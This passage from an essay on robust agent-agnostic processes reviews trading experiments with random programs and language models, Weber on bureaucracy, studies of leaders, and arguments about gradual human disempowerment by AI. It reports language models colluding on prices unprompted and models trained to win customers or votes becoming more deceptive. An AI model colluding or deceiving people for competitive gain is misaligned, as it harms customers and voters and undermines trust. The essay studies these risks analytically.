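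Shyam Sunder, an accounting scholar, came to the subject through the stock market crash of 1987, which newspapers blamed on computer programs, as he recounts in *The importance of structural rationality* (Sunder, 2023). He taught a course on program trading at Carnegie Mellon University, and in 1989 he ran a double auction with twelve traders, mostly MBA students. Theory predicted a price between $82 and $86, and the students' prices soon reached that range. He then had each student write a program to trade in their place. The programs' prices also reached the range but stayed more volatile.

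The students wanted Sunder to write a program they could compete against, so he and his colleague Dhananjay Gode wrote one with a single line of code. A seller asked for a random price between its cost and $200, and a buyer bid a random amount between zero and its value. The program had no memory, learned nothing and didn't try to maximise its profit. Gode and Sunder called it a "zero-intelligence" trader.

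A market of twelve programs that bid at random, but never at a loss, was around 99% efficient, almost the same as a market of students. Gode and Sunder suspected a bug and spent months looking for one. They published the result in 1993, along with a comparison in which the programs could also bid at a loss. In that version, prices jumped around far more and the market was no longer efficient.

Sunder explains the success of the random programs with a simple example. One buyer with a value of 1 and one seller with a cost of 0 each name a random price between 0 and 1. The bid is at least as high as the ask half the time, so expected efficiency after one round is 50%. If they can keep trying, the chance that they still haven't traded after five rounds is only 1 in 32.

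The wrong buyer may also get the good. Suppose one unit is for sale. One buyer values it at 1, and a large crowd of others value it at some lower amount β. With enough people in the crowd, their highest random bid will be very close to β. The buyer with the value of 1 outbids them with probability 1 − β. Otherwise someone in the crowd wins, and the gain is only β. The expected efficiency is therefore

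(1 − β) × 1 + β × β = 1 − β + β²,

which is lowest at β = 1/2, where it equals 75%. If the crowd values the good at nearly 1, it wins often but little is lost. If the crowd values it at nearly 0, a lot is lost when it wins, but it hardly ever does. Sunder gives the same 75% as the lower bound for this kind of auction, and 81% for a double auction in which sellers also name prices. These bounds depend on the rule that the highest bid wins. If someone handed out the good at random, efficiency could fall to nearly zero.

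Sunder concludes that a market's rules give it properties that mostly persist despite large changes in how the traders behave. This is very close to Critch's claim, although the outcome here is a good one. In the definition of a RAAP, *O* is "nearly all possible gains from trade", and *A* includes both business students and programs that pick numbers at random.

### Which traders the result covers

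In *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, Gjerstad and Shachat dispute both the finding about prices and the explanation of the efficiency. They found that the median standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 for the random programs that couldn't trade at a loss, 1.70 for people, and 1.74 for a program that learned from earlier bids which prices were likely to succeed. They ask whether anyone would say that the price of wheat had settled if successive buyers paid $624, $371 and $736 for a contract, and the same thing happened every day. So replacing people with random programs preserved efficiency but not stable prices.

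Gjerstad and Shachat also object to Gode and Sunder's description of the limit on bids as a budget rule that the market imposes on traders. An auctioneer can stop a buyer from bidding more money than she has, they argue, but he can't know what the good is worth to her, so he can't stop her from paying too much for it. The limit comes from the traders themselves, who refuse to lose money. When Gode and Sunder removed it, they changed the traders and kept the auction rules the same, and the efficiency disappeared.

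This objection seems right, and Sunder's later account partly concedes it. He writes that the theory assumes traders have the judgement to avoid losses, which he calls a very weak form of rationality. The result is still impressive because it requires so little of traders, but it covers only those who refuse to lose money. An observer could mistake this condition for a feature of the rules, as they could with the willing owner in the brick market.

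*Zero is Not Enough* (Cliff and Bruten, 1997) showed that when supply and demand are asymmetric, random programs that avoid losses can trade at an average price significantly different from the equilibrium. The difference can be predicted from probability theory alone.

A simplified auction shows how this can happen. Suppose every seller has a cost of $50, every buyer has a value of $100, and there are twice as many sellers as buyers. Human sellers who couldn't find a buyer would undercut each other until the price was close to the $50 equilibrium. Random sellers don't respond to losing customers. If random bids and asks arrive in pairs until a bid is at least as high as the ask, and the price is equally likely to be either one, the average price is $75.

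In a symmetric market, random bids and asks tend to meet in the middle, which is also where the equilibrium is. A researcher who tested only symmetric markets could therefore credit the auction with finding the right price when the match was largely a coincidence. Cliff and Bruten responded with a slightly more sophisticated program that adjusts its profit margin as it goes.

### Language models in Smith's auction

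Struski and colleagues used large language models as the 22 traders in Smith's market. They ran the market ten times with each of three models from OpenAI and Google, using the same model for every trader in a run. Each run had five rounds of at most 300 turns, and at each turn the software picked one trader at random and let it make an offer. The researchers instructed the models to maximise their profit and never to trade at a loss.

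| Traders | Trades per round (equilibrium: 6) | Spread of prices, round 1 | Spread of prices, round 5 | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Smith, 1962) | 5 to 7 | 11.8% | 3.5% | not given |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5.5 to 6.2 | 27.6% | 11.7% | 79% to 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.3 to 5.4 | 24.7% | 28.1% | 58% to 83% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.2 to 3.8 | 20.1% | 15.6% | 36% to 67% |

The spread is the standard deviation of prices around the $2.00 equilibrium, as a percentage of $2.00. In their worst round, the GPT-5.4 traders got about $2.70 of the possible $7.50. Struski and colleagues say that human markets are more efficient, but their comparison with Smith's data covers only prices and the number of trades.

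The rules were the same in all three markets, so the differences between them come from the models. Most offers improved on the previous one by one cent. Gemini traders accepted deals when the best bid and the best ask were still about 50 cents apart, whereas GPT-5.4 traders mostly waited until the gap had almost closed. Closing a $1 gap one cent at a time takes about a hundred offers, or a third of a round, so many rounds ended while profitable trades were still available.

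All three models had instructions to avoid losses, the one trait that Gode and Sunder's programs needed, and they still did much worse than 99%. The two markets differed in other ways, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. The likely reason for the gap is that a random trader occasionally makes a generous offer by accident, and GPT-5.4 hardly ever does. The auction works better with traders who barely pursue their own interest than with traders who hold out for the last cent.

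Struski and colleagues accept that longer rounds might have led to more trades. If so, the difference between the models would be partly due to speed, and a market without a time limit would be more agent-agnostic than this one. They were also surprised that the smallest model came closest to human behaviour, though they had not designed the experiment to measure the effect of size.

### Copies of one model, and mixtures

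*Machine Spirits* (2026) describes experiments that, unlike those of Struski and colleagues, included markets with more than one model. In each market, six AI agents predict the price of an asset. Such markets can develop bubbles, in which the price rises far above what the asset's earnings justify. When all six agents were copies of the same model, some models produced a bubble in every run and others never did. Only Qwen3-32B's results varied between runs.

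This process is robust but not agent-agnostic. Someone who had tested only one model would see the same outcome every time and might conclude that the market's rules caused it. But replacing the six copies with six copies of another model could reverse the outcome.

When the researchers put six different models in one market, the results varied widely between runs with identical settings. The agents still coordinated to some extent. To measure this, the researchers split the average squared error of the forecasts into the squared error of the average forecast, which all the agents share, and the variance of the forecasts. For example, if the price is $100 and three agents predict $105 while three predict $115, the average forecast is $10 too high, which contributes 100, and the variance contributes 25, so the shared part is 80% of the total. In the mixed markets, the shared part was 41%.

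These results make it harder to predict how an economy of AI agents would behave. If most companies delegated their decisions to the same model, the outcome might be very regular, but it would depend on which model they chose. If they used many models, nobody could infer the outcome from tests of each model alone.

AI agents also do badly in some markets where people manage to cooperate. In a market for credence goods, such as car repairs, the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. Suppose a small repair costs the mechanic $20 and sells for $60, while a big one costs $60 and sells for $140. The mechanic earns twice as much from the big repair, so a careful customer will suspect that he recommends it to everybody.

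According to *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), agents running on GPT-5.1 set prices without considering such incentives. When buyers and sellers met only once, the sellers often offered deals that the buyer could expect to lose on, and many markets broke down. People in similar experiments were substantially better at establishing cooperation. Instructing the AI sellers to care about others made them more honest but didn't improve their pricing.

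The same agents then traded over several rounds. Sellers quickly lowered their prices, buyers came back, and efficiency was much higher. The rule change thus revived the market without replacing any agents, as Critch would hope. But fraud remained widespread because buyers looked mostly at price, and a single seller usually attracted the vast majority of buyers.

### Prices above the competitive level

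Other experiments concern sellers who repeatedly set prices in competition with each other. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), found that language models in this position soon charged more than the competitive price, though no one had told them to collude. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes earlier work in which much simpler learning algorithms, acting independently and unable to communicate, had already arrived at prices above the competitive level. The paper also describes companies run by language models that divided a market between them without exchanging messages.

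If high prices appear with such different kinds of software, they look like an example of a harmful outcome that doesn't depend on the agents. But Struski and colleagues give a reason for caution. Treating high prices as a sign of collusion assumes that honest competitors would have reached the equilibrium, and the language models they tested often didn't reach it in an auction with 22 traders. For example, GPT-5.4 mini's average price never fell below $2.13, and Gemini's was $2.24 in the last round.

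Customers pay too much either way, but the fix depends on the cause. A ban on collusion would do nothing about software that is simply bad at competing. *Institutional AI* also cites a 2026 study in which online platforms and sellers each learned to exploit the biases of AI shopping assistants, without any agreement between them. In this case AI replaces the customers, and the harm depends on the assistants' weaknesses.

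### Models trained to win customers, votes and attention

In all these markets, the models did not change. In a competitive industry, companies will also train their models on whatever succeeds, a version of the selection loop described in the last section. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested how such training affects a model's honesty. The title alludes to a 2014 essay by Scott Alexander, in which the god Moloch stands for competition that leaves everyone worse off.

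El and Zou used two small models that anyone can download, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and three kinds of contest:

1. A model reads a real product description, a political candidate's biography or a news article, and writes two messages based on it, such as two sales pitches. Its instructions tell it to be truthful.
2. Twenty simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini with a different life story for each, explain what they think of the messages and choose one.
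3. The model trains on the message that the majority preferred. In a second version of the training, it also learns to predict what the audience thought.
4. The trained model competes against its untrained version on products, candidates or articles that it hasn't seen, and GPT-4o checks the messages of both for deception.

A model that gained nothing from training would win 50% of the contests. The table shows how often each trained model won and what share of its messages was deceptive. Deception means misrepresenting the product in sales and spreading disinformation in the other contests.

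| Contest | Model | Wins, trained on choices | Wins, trained on choices and thoughts | Deceptive before training | Deceptive, trained on choices | Deceptive, trained on choices and thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.1% | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 56.3% | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 52.4% | 53.0% | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.2% | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
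| Social media | Qwen | 55.4% | 57.5% | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.8% | 52.4% | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

Deception rose in every row except the last, where Llama got more attention while spreading less disinformation. The largest relative increase was for Qwen on social media, where the rate nearly tripled. In one example, a post gave a bombing's death toll as 80, while the article gave it as at least 78.

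Some of the increases are small in absolute terms. Qwen's rate of misrepresentation in sales rose by more than half after training on choices, but only from about 9 pitches to 15 out of 1,024. Qwen also gained almost no customers from the training, so the extra deception didn't accompany success in that contest. The paper's opening summary makes the trade-off look neater by combining figures from different training methods or models. For instance, it pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the method that produced that gain raised deception by 5.7%.

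El and Zou checked some of their results with people. Human participants preferred the trained Llama's sales pitch to the untrained one's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), closely matching the simulation. GPT-4o's judgements mostly agreed with human ones on 100 messages, though it missed some messages that encouraged unsafe behaviour.

They then replaced the audience with simulated people who had only an age, sex, income, education and place of residence instead of a life story. The trained models again won more contests. Misrepresentation in sales still rose, by 18.0% on average, and populist rhetoric in election messages rose by 19.3%. But election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by 5.7%. Whether competition made the models behave worse therefore depended partly on the audience.

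Two small models are a narrow sample of possible competitors, and neither had unusually strong training in honesty. A comparison with models trained on randomly chosen messages would help separate the effect of winning from the effect of any further training. El and Zou point out that real users know things from outside the conversation and can punish a made-up claim, which a simulated audience may not do. Other companies can also block such training, as OpenAI's safeguards did when El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini on the election task through OpenAI's service.

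### Sharing a lake

In a shared-resource game, each participant gains by taking more, but everybody loses if the resource runs out. Suppose five fishers share a lake with 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever they leave doubles every month, up to 100 tonnes. Each can take 10 tonnes a month indefinitely. If each takes 15, the remaining 25 tonnes grow to only 50, and the next month's harvest empties the lake.

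*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation of games like this played by five copies of one model. All but the most powerful models of the time failed to sustain the resource, and even the best succeeded in fewer than 54% of runs. Agents needed to talk to each other to do well. When a greedier agent joined a cooperating group, the group became more unequal and in some cases used up the resource.

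In GovSim, collapse was the outcome closest to being agent-agnostic. It persisted when one weaker model was swapped for another, but not always when the strongest models were used. This makes collapse a better small-scale analogue of Critch's stories than an efficient auction.

Researchers can change what the agents know without changing the rules of the game or the models. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes one such intervention, based on the idea that models may not foresee the long-term effect of their harvests. Before each harvest, the simulation gives every agent the amount above which the resource would shrink if everyone took that much. The original researchers found that agents did significantly better with this information, so in this case at least some of the collapse came from poor foresight.

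### Which outcomes held

| Source | Outcome measured | Who was replaced by whom | Did the outcome hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunder | Nearly all possible gains from trade | Students by random programs that avoid losses | Yes, around 99% for both |
| Gjerstad and Shachat | Nearly all possible gains from trade | Random programs that avoid losses by random programs that don't | No |
| Gjerstad and Shachat | Stable prices | People by random programs that avoid losses | No, prices varied about five times as much |
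| Cliff and Bruten | Average price at equilibrium | Ideal competitors by random programs | Not when supply and demand were asymmetric |
| Struski and colleagues | Convergence to the equilibrium price | People by language models | No, only partly with GPT-5.4 mini |
| Struski and colleagues | Share of possible gains from trade | One language model by another | No, between 36% and 91% depending on model and round |
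| *Machine Spirits* | Bubble or no bubble | Six copies of one model by six copies of another | No, it depended on the model |
| *Machine Spirits* | Same result in every run | Six copies of one model by six different models | No |
| *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* | Cooperation between informed sellers and buyers who meet once | People by GPT-5.1 | No, many markets broke down |
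| El and Zou | More deception after training to win | Qwen by Llama | In sales and elections, but not on social media |
| El and Zou | More deception after training to win | An audience with life stories by one with only demographic details | In sales, but not in elections |
| *Cooperate or Collapse* | Collapse of a shared resource | One language model by another | Yes, except with the most powerful models, which sometimes avoided it |

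## Bureaucracies and governments when the office-holders are replaced

Nobody can replace everyone in a government at once, as an experimenter can replace every trader in a laboratory market. Social scientists have instead studied what changes after deaths, elections and conquests replace some of the people in a government.

The German sociologist Max Weber gave the classic account of bureaucracy in *Economy and Society* (1921/22), published after his death. *Weberian Bureaucracy* (Sager and Rosser, 2021) describes his model as an ideal type, a simplified picture that real administrations resemble to varying degrees. In his account, general rules fix the duties of each office, written files record its work, and full-time officials train for their posts and live on a salary. They owe loyalty to the purpose of the office, not to a person. When a post falls vacant, the superior appoints somebody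 else to do its duties rather than taking them over.

Weber thought that a bureaucracy would work for anybody who gained control of it. An enemy who occupies a country needs to change only the top officials. The rest carry on because everyone, above all the enemy, has an interest in their doing so. Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, had made his ministers completely dependent on him by removing every independent statesman. When he resigned, he was surprised to see them keep running their offices as if only one figure in the machine had been replaced.

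From these examples, we would expect an administration to keep working when its staff change, but to serve a different purpose when the people in control change. A tax office that raised money for a king's schools in May can raise it for an occupying army in June, with the same clerks, forms and deadlines. If the outcome is defined as collecting the state's taxes, the process is a RAAP for almost any set of trained officials, but whether those taxes pay for schools depends on who is in charge.

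Weber didn't think officials were purely passive. A minister facing them is "a dilettante facing the expert", he wrote, and they protect this advantage by keeping their knowledge secret. They also share an interest in keeping the apparatus going. According to *Max Weber*, a commentary on his theory, he attacked the Prussian bureaucracy's claim to be an objective servant of society, above politics. But he thought the apparatus needed direction from someone at the top who was not purely a bureaucrat.

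Weber's prediction about staff holds less well when many of them leave together. *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, 2022) studied Brazilian towns where a new party had narrowly won the mayor's office. The winners brought in new staff, including in the schools. The schools stayed open, as Weber would expect, but pupils' test scores ended up 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower than in towns where the old party had held on. A drop of 0.08 would take an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 47th.

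### Leaders who die in office

Comparing a country before and after a change of leader isn't enough to show whether the leader matters. *Leaders*, a set of lecture slides by Olken, explains that presidents are more likely to lose elections when the economy is doing badly. If growth then recovers, the new president may get credit for a recovery that would have happened anyway. Coups raise the same problem, because they are less likely when growth is good.

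Economic growth can affect when leaders are replaced, so Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, studied leaders who died in office from illness or accident, because the timing of such deaths doesn't usually depend on growth. They compared each country's growth in the years before and after 57 of these deaths since the Second World War.

Averaging the changes wouldn't work, because some of the dead leaders were good for growth and others were bad. Suppose growth rises by 3 percentage points after one death and falls by 3 points after another. The average change is zero, although both countries changed a great deal. Jones and Olken therefore asked whether the changes, in either direction, were larger than a country's growth normally shows between two periods. To put this in symbols, let growth under a leader be the country's usual rate plus the leader's effect *q* plus luck. If the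 successor's effect is *q′*, the death changes growth by

(*q′* − *q*) + the change in luck.

If *q* and *q′* are uncorrelated and both have standard deviation σ, the first part has variance 2σ². Years without a leader's death show how much variance luck produces, so any extra variance in years with a death suggests that leaders have an effect.

Economic growth changed more when leaders were replaced than chance would explain. Jones and Olken estimated that a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, which makes an economy roughly 16% larger after ten years. If a successor's quality is unrelated to the predecessor's, the typical gap in annual growth between one leader and the next is √2 × 1.5, or about 2.1 points.

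The effect of leaders' deaths on growth came mainly from autocracies, where leaders face fewer constraints. In democracies, Jones and Olken couldn't distinguish the changes after a death from ordinary fluctuations, though splitting 57 deaths into two groups leaves few cases in each. The result fits the example of the brick market with a minimum price, where the rules stopped one owner's preferences from deciding the outcome for everyone. Courts, parliaments and elections seem to limit a leader's effect on growth in a similar way. Leaders can still affect other outcomes, such as which groups pay more tax.

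Structural features that hardly change, such as geography, also can't easily explain why a country's growth varies so much from decade to decade. The survey *National Leadership and Economic Growth* reports a correlation of only about 0.3 between a country's average growth in one decade and the next, so one decade's growth accounts for about 9% (0.3 squared) of the differences in the next. Leaders change at about the right pace to explain these swings, but so do wars and commodity prices, which is why the evidence from leaders' deaths matters more than the correlation.

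The finding can also mislead people about individual rulers. *Leader Value Added*, a World Bank paper, mentions that fast growth is part of the case for famous autocrats such as Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore and Paul Kagame of Rwanda. But evidence that autocrats vary more doesn't show that they do better on average. When a country replaces a constrained leader with an unconstrained one, its results depend more on that person, for better or worse.

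In all 57 cases, one human succeeded another, and the same political system usually chose both. A dead ruler's deputy or brother may think much as the ruler did. If successors resemble their predecessors, a leader's death changes less than it would if the successor were chosen at random, and the study understates how much leaders matter. The study is even weaker evidence about what would happen if something other than a human took the post.

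### Managers who change firms

In *Managing with Style* (2003), Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar followed top managers of large American companies as they moved between firms. Their method separates a firm's persistent practices from those a manager brings to each firm. If borrowing rises at every firm a manager joins, and industry conditions don't explain the rise, the manager is a plausible cause.

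"Managing with Style" (Bertrand and Schoar, 2003) found that managers had personal patterns in investment, borrowing and the way they organised firms, and that some of these patterns were related to the firms' performance. Managers with an MBA tended to be more aggressive, while those from earlier generations were more conservative. This is evidence that, at least among large companies, competition does not force every firm to behave the same way regardless of its manager. If borrowing the wrong amount bankrupted a firm within a month, its manager would have no room to follow a personal pattern.

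But boards don't appoint managers at random. A board that has already decided to cut costs will look for a cost-cutter, and the cuts will then seem to be the new manager's doing. In *Managers with and without Style*, Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013) found no unusual changes in company policy after chief executives left for reasons outside the board's control, such as death or ill health. They did find such changes after boards had forced a chief executive out. So some of what Bertrand and Schoar attributed to managers was probably due to the boards that hired them.

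The two studies of companies are compatible. An owner who wants a different strategy and hires someone to carry it out is also an agent, and replacing that owner might have changed the outcome. In Weber's terms, the board is the master and the chief executive is closer to a senior official. An observer who compares only chief executives may wrongly conclude that no individual matters, because the people who matter are the owners and board members above them.

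### Crews that keep changing

People can also design a process to keep producing good outcomes when its office-holders are replaced. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch agreed with the computer scientist Tom Dietterich that AI developers should learn from high-reliability organisations, which run dangerous operations for long periods with very few serious accidents. Critch wrote that these organisations have many beneficial agent-agnostic processes and control loops, citing studies by the social scientists Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and Todd LaPorte.

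*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, LaPorte and Roberts, 1987) describes flight operations on American aircraft carriers. Jets land on a short, moving deck crowded with fuel, weapons and people, many of them very young. The Navy moves sailors and officers to new postings every few years, so a ship is always losing the people who know it best. An organisation that depended on a few experts would fail regularly under these conditions.

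The crews coped partly by training constantly and having several people check the same thing. Even the most junior sailor on deck could stop flight operations on seeing a danger, without asking a superior, and wasn't punished for being wrong. This control loop works whichever sailor is closest to the danger.

Training limits the kinds of agents in the process even as individuals change. An aircraft carrier can absorb thousands of recruits because it trains them to know the signals and speak up. It wouldn't survive a crew too frightened to stop a landing, however skilled they were. Critch called these processes "human-implemented", and several of them rely on traits people already have, such as unease when something looks wrong and a strong wish not to die in a fire. An AI system on the same deck might notice far more problems but be much less likely to object, so its designers would have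 to make it willing to do so.

The evidence for these practices is also weaker than their reputation suggests. The researchers chose organisations with good records and described what they did, but organisations with bad records may have done many of the same things. A navy has a large budget and no competitor that can take its customers by skipping the checks, whereas a company in Critch's stories has to worry about both money and competitors.

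### When the new office-holder is a machine

In the cases described so far, office-holders were replaced by other people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, considers what happens when AI replaces them. It argues that economies, states and cultures have stayed roughly in line with human interests because they need human participation to thrive. Once machines are more competitive at the work, institutions can keep growing without looking after people. This can happen without any AI system seeking power or planning a takeover.

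In this argument, the competitive process depends fairly little on who takes part. If software is cheaper than clerks and a ministry's rivals use it, the ministry will replace its clerks whether the minister is kind or greedy. But the harmful outcome depends on what replaces the clerks. Governments have often swapped expensive clerks for cheaper ones, and they still needed people afterwards. If AI replaces all the clerks, and most other workers too, governments may no longer need people. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) classifies the gradual loss of control as a multi-agent risk and leaves open whether humans or AI systems cause it, but that openness does not extend to who loses the work.

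Tax shows the mechanism most simply. Suppose a government takes 30% of everything people earn, and a dollar spent on schools and clinics eventually raises their output by $4. The government gets $1.20 back, so even a ruler who cares only about revenue will spend the dollar. In general, the spending pays for itself if

*t* × *m* > 1,

where *t* is the tax rate and *m* is the extra output per dollar spent. Now suppose AI does much of the work, and healthier, better-educated people add only $2 of output for each dollar. The government gets 60 cents back and a selfish ruler closes the school. The ruler, the tax rate and the law are all the same as before.

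The government could still afford the school after the change. If AI raised its revenue from $300 billion to $3 trillion, a $100 billion education budget would fall from a third of revenue to about 3%. A ruler who has to win elections, or who likes children, could pay for it more easily than before. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is therefore about the loss of one reason to serve people. How much harm follows depends on the strength of the remaining reasons, which vary most from one ruler to another.

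*Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, an online essay, raises the possibility that robot soldiers would obey orders that human soldiers would refuse, and that governments could find and destroy dissenters cheaply. Suppose a ruler orders twenty units to fire on protesters, and each commander has an independent 10% chance of refusing. The chance that all twenty obey is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If one AI model with the same 10% chance of refusing controls all twenty units, the chance is 90%. Real refusals aren't independent, since soldiers watch one another and mutinies spread, but this dependence often helps the protesters.

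Weber described the ideal official as nearly mechanical. He wrote that bureaucracy develops more perfectly the more it removes love, hatred and everything else that escapes calculation. He also reported that lawyers angrily rejected the picture of a judge as an automaton that takes in documents and fees at the top and produces verdicts at the bottom. An AI system could come closer to this picture than any official has. Weber thought that, outside modern bureaucracy, officials could match its precision only where a lord had absolute power over them, for instance because they were slaves.

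If AI officials obeyed that completely, the person at the top might matter more than before. Civil servants who delay, leak or resign are one of the constraints on a leader, and Jones and Olken found that individual leaders had the largest effects where constraints were weakest. Replacing officials could therefore make a government less agent-agnostic at the top, even as every post below becomes easier to fill. However, the leader would still be an amateur supervising experts, and AI experts would be much harder to understand. A leader who can't follow what the tax system is doing doesn't really control it, even if the AIs running it are obedient.

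### Whether being needed protects anyone

Weber also supplies an objection to Kulveit and colleagues, since he denied that being indispensable gives a group power. He pointed out that slaves were indispensable wherever they did most of the work, yet they had no power. Their masters had a reason to feed them but no reason to let them vote. Being needed helps people only when they can also withhold what others need, by striking, emigrating, refusing to fight or hiding their income.

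As AI spreads, people could lose their influence before machines do most of the work, if new surveillance makes strikes and tax evasion impossible. People could also keep some influence after machines have taken over the work, if they still control something else, such as the courts or the electricity supply. According to the essay on riflemen, hackers and saboteurs might still disrupt large systems when mass protests no longer worked.

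*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, an online critique by a self-described newcomer to AI safety, questions Kulveit and colleagues' starting claim that present societies are "fairly aligned" with human preferences. Kulveit and colleagues add in a footnote that these societies are neither perfect nor necessarily just. The critique cites a 2014 study in which Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 American policy issues between 1981 and 2002. When most citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, the citizens generally lost, though researchers dispute how to interpret this. The government that Gilens and Page studied depended heavily on ordinary workers for its taxes. If Gilens and Page are right, being needed gave those workers less influence than the disempowerment argument suggests, so they have less to lose from being replaced but may also be less able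 to prevent it.

*The Emergence of Weak, Despotic and Inclusive States* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2017) offers a different account of why some states serve people. It models a long contest between a state controlled by a ruler or elite and the rest of society. In the model, similar countries can end up with weak states, despotic states, or states that keep competing with their citizens. States of this last kind become the most capable.

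On this account, an AI system that fills a post also shifts the balance of power between the state and its citizens toward whichever side uses it. Automated police strengthen the government, for example, while cheap AI lawyers or accountants strengthen citizens. A modest advantage could matter a great deal in a country where the two are closely matched, but very little where the state already dominates. Two countries that automated the same posts in the same year could therefore end up with quite different governments.

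### Resistance

The philosopher Petr Jedlička objected to gradual scenarios for a similar reason in *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026). He examined the argument of Kulveit and colleagues and one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. He thinks both treat technology as the main driver and people as onlookers. The feedback loops in these scenarios only make things worse, and he finds none in which people see what is happening, object, and slow it down.

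Jedlička describes several such loops. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. People whose jobs depend on AI companies may form a bloc to defend those companies, and people who lose their jobs may form one against AI. People who grow attached to AI companions may also defend AI, while others resent being managed by software. A widely believed prediction can also change the outcome, so a prediction of disaster can defeat itself and a rumour of bankruptcy can bring down a sound bank. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for the point at which people's responses to the AI they expect become strong enough to redirect its development.

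He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union protects workers more strongly, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls the economy, so either might limit the disruption more than the United States. Kulveit and colleagues, by contrast, describe a global and permanent disempowerment.

These objections show that the scenarios leave out factors that have mattered before, but not how much those factors would matter this time. Jedlička concedes that machine-breakers often had only a short-lived impact, and that a failed revolt can strengthen the people it was meant to remove. He also allows that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupted them. Competition between countries could also weaken his point about divergence. In one of Critch's stories, strict countries either relax their rules or lose significance, and a defender of Kulveit and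 colleagues could argue that a cautious Europe would face the same choice.

A defender could also point out that several of Jedlička's examples depend on people being needed. The screenwriters had leverage because studios couldn't easily make programmes without them, whereas a strike by workers AI has already replaced would cost their former employer nothing. Jedlička notes that Kulveit and colleagues mention revolution only briefly and assume that AI-equipped security forces would contain it. Revolution deserves more discussion than that, but the assumption does answer the historical comparison, since past crowds faced human soldiers who sometimes changed sides.

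The disagreement is therefore largely about timing. Resistance has the best chance while employers still need workers and governments still need soldiers, but most people have little reason to resist until they begin to lose those roles. If AI displaces screenwriters ten years before it can replace soldiers and engineers, the screenwriters can organise and find allies who still have leverage, but if it displaces nearly everyone within two years, there may be no time to do this. People who foresee the loss could act before it arrives, and this part of Jedlička's argument depends least on their still being needed later.

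Oil-producing countries give a rough idea of what happens when a government's income stops depending on its people's work. Many of them are autocracies, which fits the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, although researchers disagree about whether oil is the cause. Norway found large oil fields in 1969, when it already had a long-established democracy and strong trade unions. It has since saved much of the oil money in a public fund and kept its generous services. This suggests a country's institutions when the new income arrives can determine who benefits from it. But Norway still needed Norwegians to staff its hospitals, pay its other taxes and work on the rigs, so it never faced the full replacement that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

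## Whether well-aligned AI systems would stop the process

Kulveit and colleagues describe people losing control of their institutions without any AI system planning a takeover. Several researchers who commented on Critch's post in 2021 doubted that such a process could kill everyone while each AI system served its owner properly. They thought Critch's stories depended on AI systems failing to do what their owners wanted. Alignment researchers already work on that problem, so if these critics are right, solving it would prevent most of the disasters that Critch attributes to competition.

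Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment theory, wrote that the management assistants and DAOs in the stories weren't aligned with the goals of their users and owners. She accepted that a world with many AI systems could need extra research. Systems that serve different users might settle on an outcome that all the users dislike, as fishers do when they empty a lake. A system that serves several people needs a way to balance their wishes. Aligned systems might have to hold out against unaligned ones, and she suspected that they would need a significant head start. But she didn't think the stories highlighted any of these difficulties.

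Critch asked how she had inferred misalignment. If she could point to a particular decision in the stories, he offered to explain how a well-aligned system might have made it. This was a fair request, since a bad ending doesn't prove that anybody's AI disobeyed. Kosoy, Christiano and Carl Shulman, who had helped devise the mathematical model of the AI race, each supplied part of a more general argument:

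1. Every powerful AI system does what its principal wants and doesn't lie to its principal.
2. The principals want to stay alive.
3. An AI system that can run a company or an army can also foresee that a process will kill everyone, and will warn its principal.
4. A few governments have the power to stop the process, and they are few enough to reach an agreement.

If all four claims hold, somebody stops the process in time. The outcomes Critch describes can therefore occur only if at least one claim fails, and his critics thought alignment was by far the most likely failure.

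The critics' argument is compatible with part of what Critch claimed. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* predicts that aligning "this or that AI system or company" won't be enough, whereas the critics imagine aligning all of them. A process can continue after the first kind of change but stop after the second, as in the brick market with two willing owners.

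### What an aligned company would do differently

Christiano asked why any company in the Production Web would aim to maximise production if it were aligned with its shareholders. He pointed out that an aligned company would also automate fully, trade with other automated companies and produce about as efficiently as possible, so for years it would look exactly like the companies in the story. The difference would appear when the company spent its proceeds, because it would spend them on what its shareholders wanted, including food and breathable air.

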